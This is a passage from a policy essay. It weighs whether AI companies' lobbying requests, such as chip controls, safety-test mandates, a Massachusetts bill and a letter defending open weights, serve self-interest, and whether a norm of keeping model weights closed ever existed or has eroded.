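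The comparison with café inspections works for ordinary safety rules, but less well for open weights. A café can pass by cleaning its kitchen, but an open-weight model might fail a strict test because users can remove its safeguards, and its developer may have no fix except to withhold the weights. If so, a rule that treated open and closed models identically would still block most open releases of dangerous models. Amodei could reply that safety tests are meant to block such releases. Whether the rule is also regulatory capture depends on whether the tests measure real danger, which Sacks and Amodei could in principle settle by examining the tests.

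### What each company has asked for

| Request | Who made it | Effect on its own business |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls on China | Anthropic | Slows Chinese competitors |
| Action against distillation | Anthropic; OpenAI has also warned about the practice | Protects what both companies sell |
| Mandatory safety tests for all highly capable models | Anthropic | Adds cost and delay for Anthropic, and probably more for open-weight rivals |
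| A Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months, public reports and fines | Anthropic | Adds cost and legal risk |
| A Massachusetts bill without those requirements | OpenAI | Adds less cost |
| No premature restrictions on open models | OpenAI and Google, by signing the letter | Protects gpt-oss and Gemma, but also cheaper competitors |

Most of these requests would help the company that made them. They could still be sincere, but requests that would burden the company are better evidence of sincerity. According to Axios, the stricter Massachusetts bill would let the state's attorney general sue Anthropic. The transparency rules Anthropic proposed in 2025 would also have applied only to companies with annual revenue above $100 million or annual spending on research and equipment above $1 billion. A company trying to keep out small competitors would have wanted the rules to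 cover them.

The last row is hard to explain if companies simply lobby for their own profits, because OpenAI and Google make much more from closed models than from open ones. They may have decided that restrictions on open models could lead to restrictions on their own. The government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 the month before, and OpenAI was about to discuss its upcoming releases with the White House. Both companies also sell to programmers, many of whom like open models and noticed which companies hadn't signed.

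OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different versions of the same state bill, and they were on opposite sides of the July letter. None of the requests in the table would forbid a company from publishing the weights of a model that passed its safety tests. Officials were considering restrictions in July, so the three companies had a good opportunity to turn a shared norm into law, but judging by their public positions, they didn't try to.

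### Erosion or absence

Norm erosion is the weakening of a norm as violations multiply and go unpunished. One plausible account is that this has happened to closed weights. In 2019 several developers followed OpenAI's example and temporarily withheld their strongest language models. Then Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others published the weights of increasingly powerful models and suffered little for it. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, and in July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed a defence of open weights.

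DeepSeek and Moonshot never accepted a rule against publishing their best weights, so their releases are not evidence that such a norm has eroded. The three companies that might have held the norm have kept their flagship models closed throughout.

The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish arguments about how a norm applies from arguments about whether it is valid. The first kind can go on for years without damaging the norm, but the second is more likely to weaken it. When OpenAI published test results to show that gpt-oss was safe enough to release, it was at most arguing about how a norm applied. By signing the letter, it endorsed an attack on the norm's main justification.

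If a norm had been keeping the weights closed, this change in what the companies were willing to say should have made them at least a little more willing to release weights. But Google and OpenAI withheld the weights of their flagship models before they signed and have continued to do so since. They seem to have had some other reason, whether money, fear of misuse or both. The companies might still hold the norm privately and have signed only for appearances, but it would be odd to hide a belief that usually improves their reputation.

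Apart from the early and temporary norm of 2019, the companies have therefore probably never had a shared norm specifically about weights that could erode. They do seem to share a newer norm, which is to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and to publish the results. All three have written it into their frameworks, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly criticised a competitor for ignoring it. If a model were dangerous enough, that norm alone might lead a company to keep the weights closed.

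It is unclear whether the companies hold one another to closed weights, mainly because none of the three has yet done much that the others would punish under such a norm. If OpenAI published the weights of Astra tomorrow, Anthropic and Google might object furiously, which could be evidence that the norm already existed. But their reaction would be hard to interpret, because a free copy of Astra would also take a large share of their customers.
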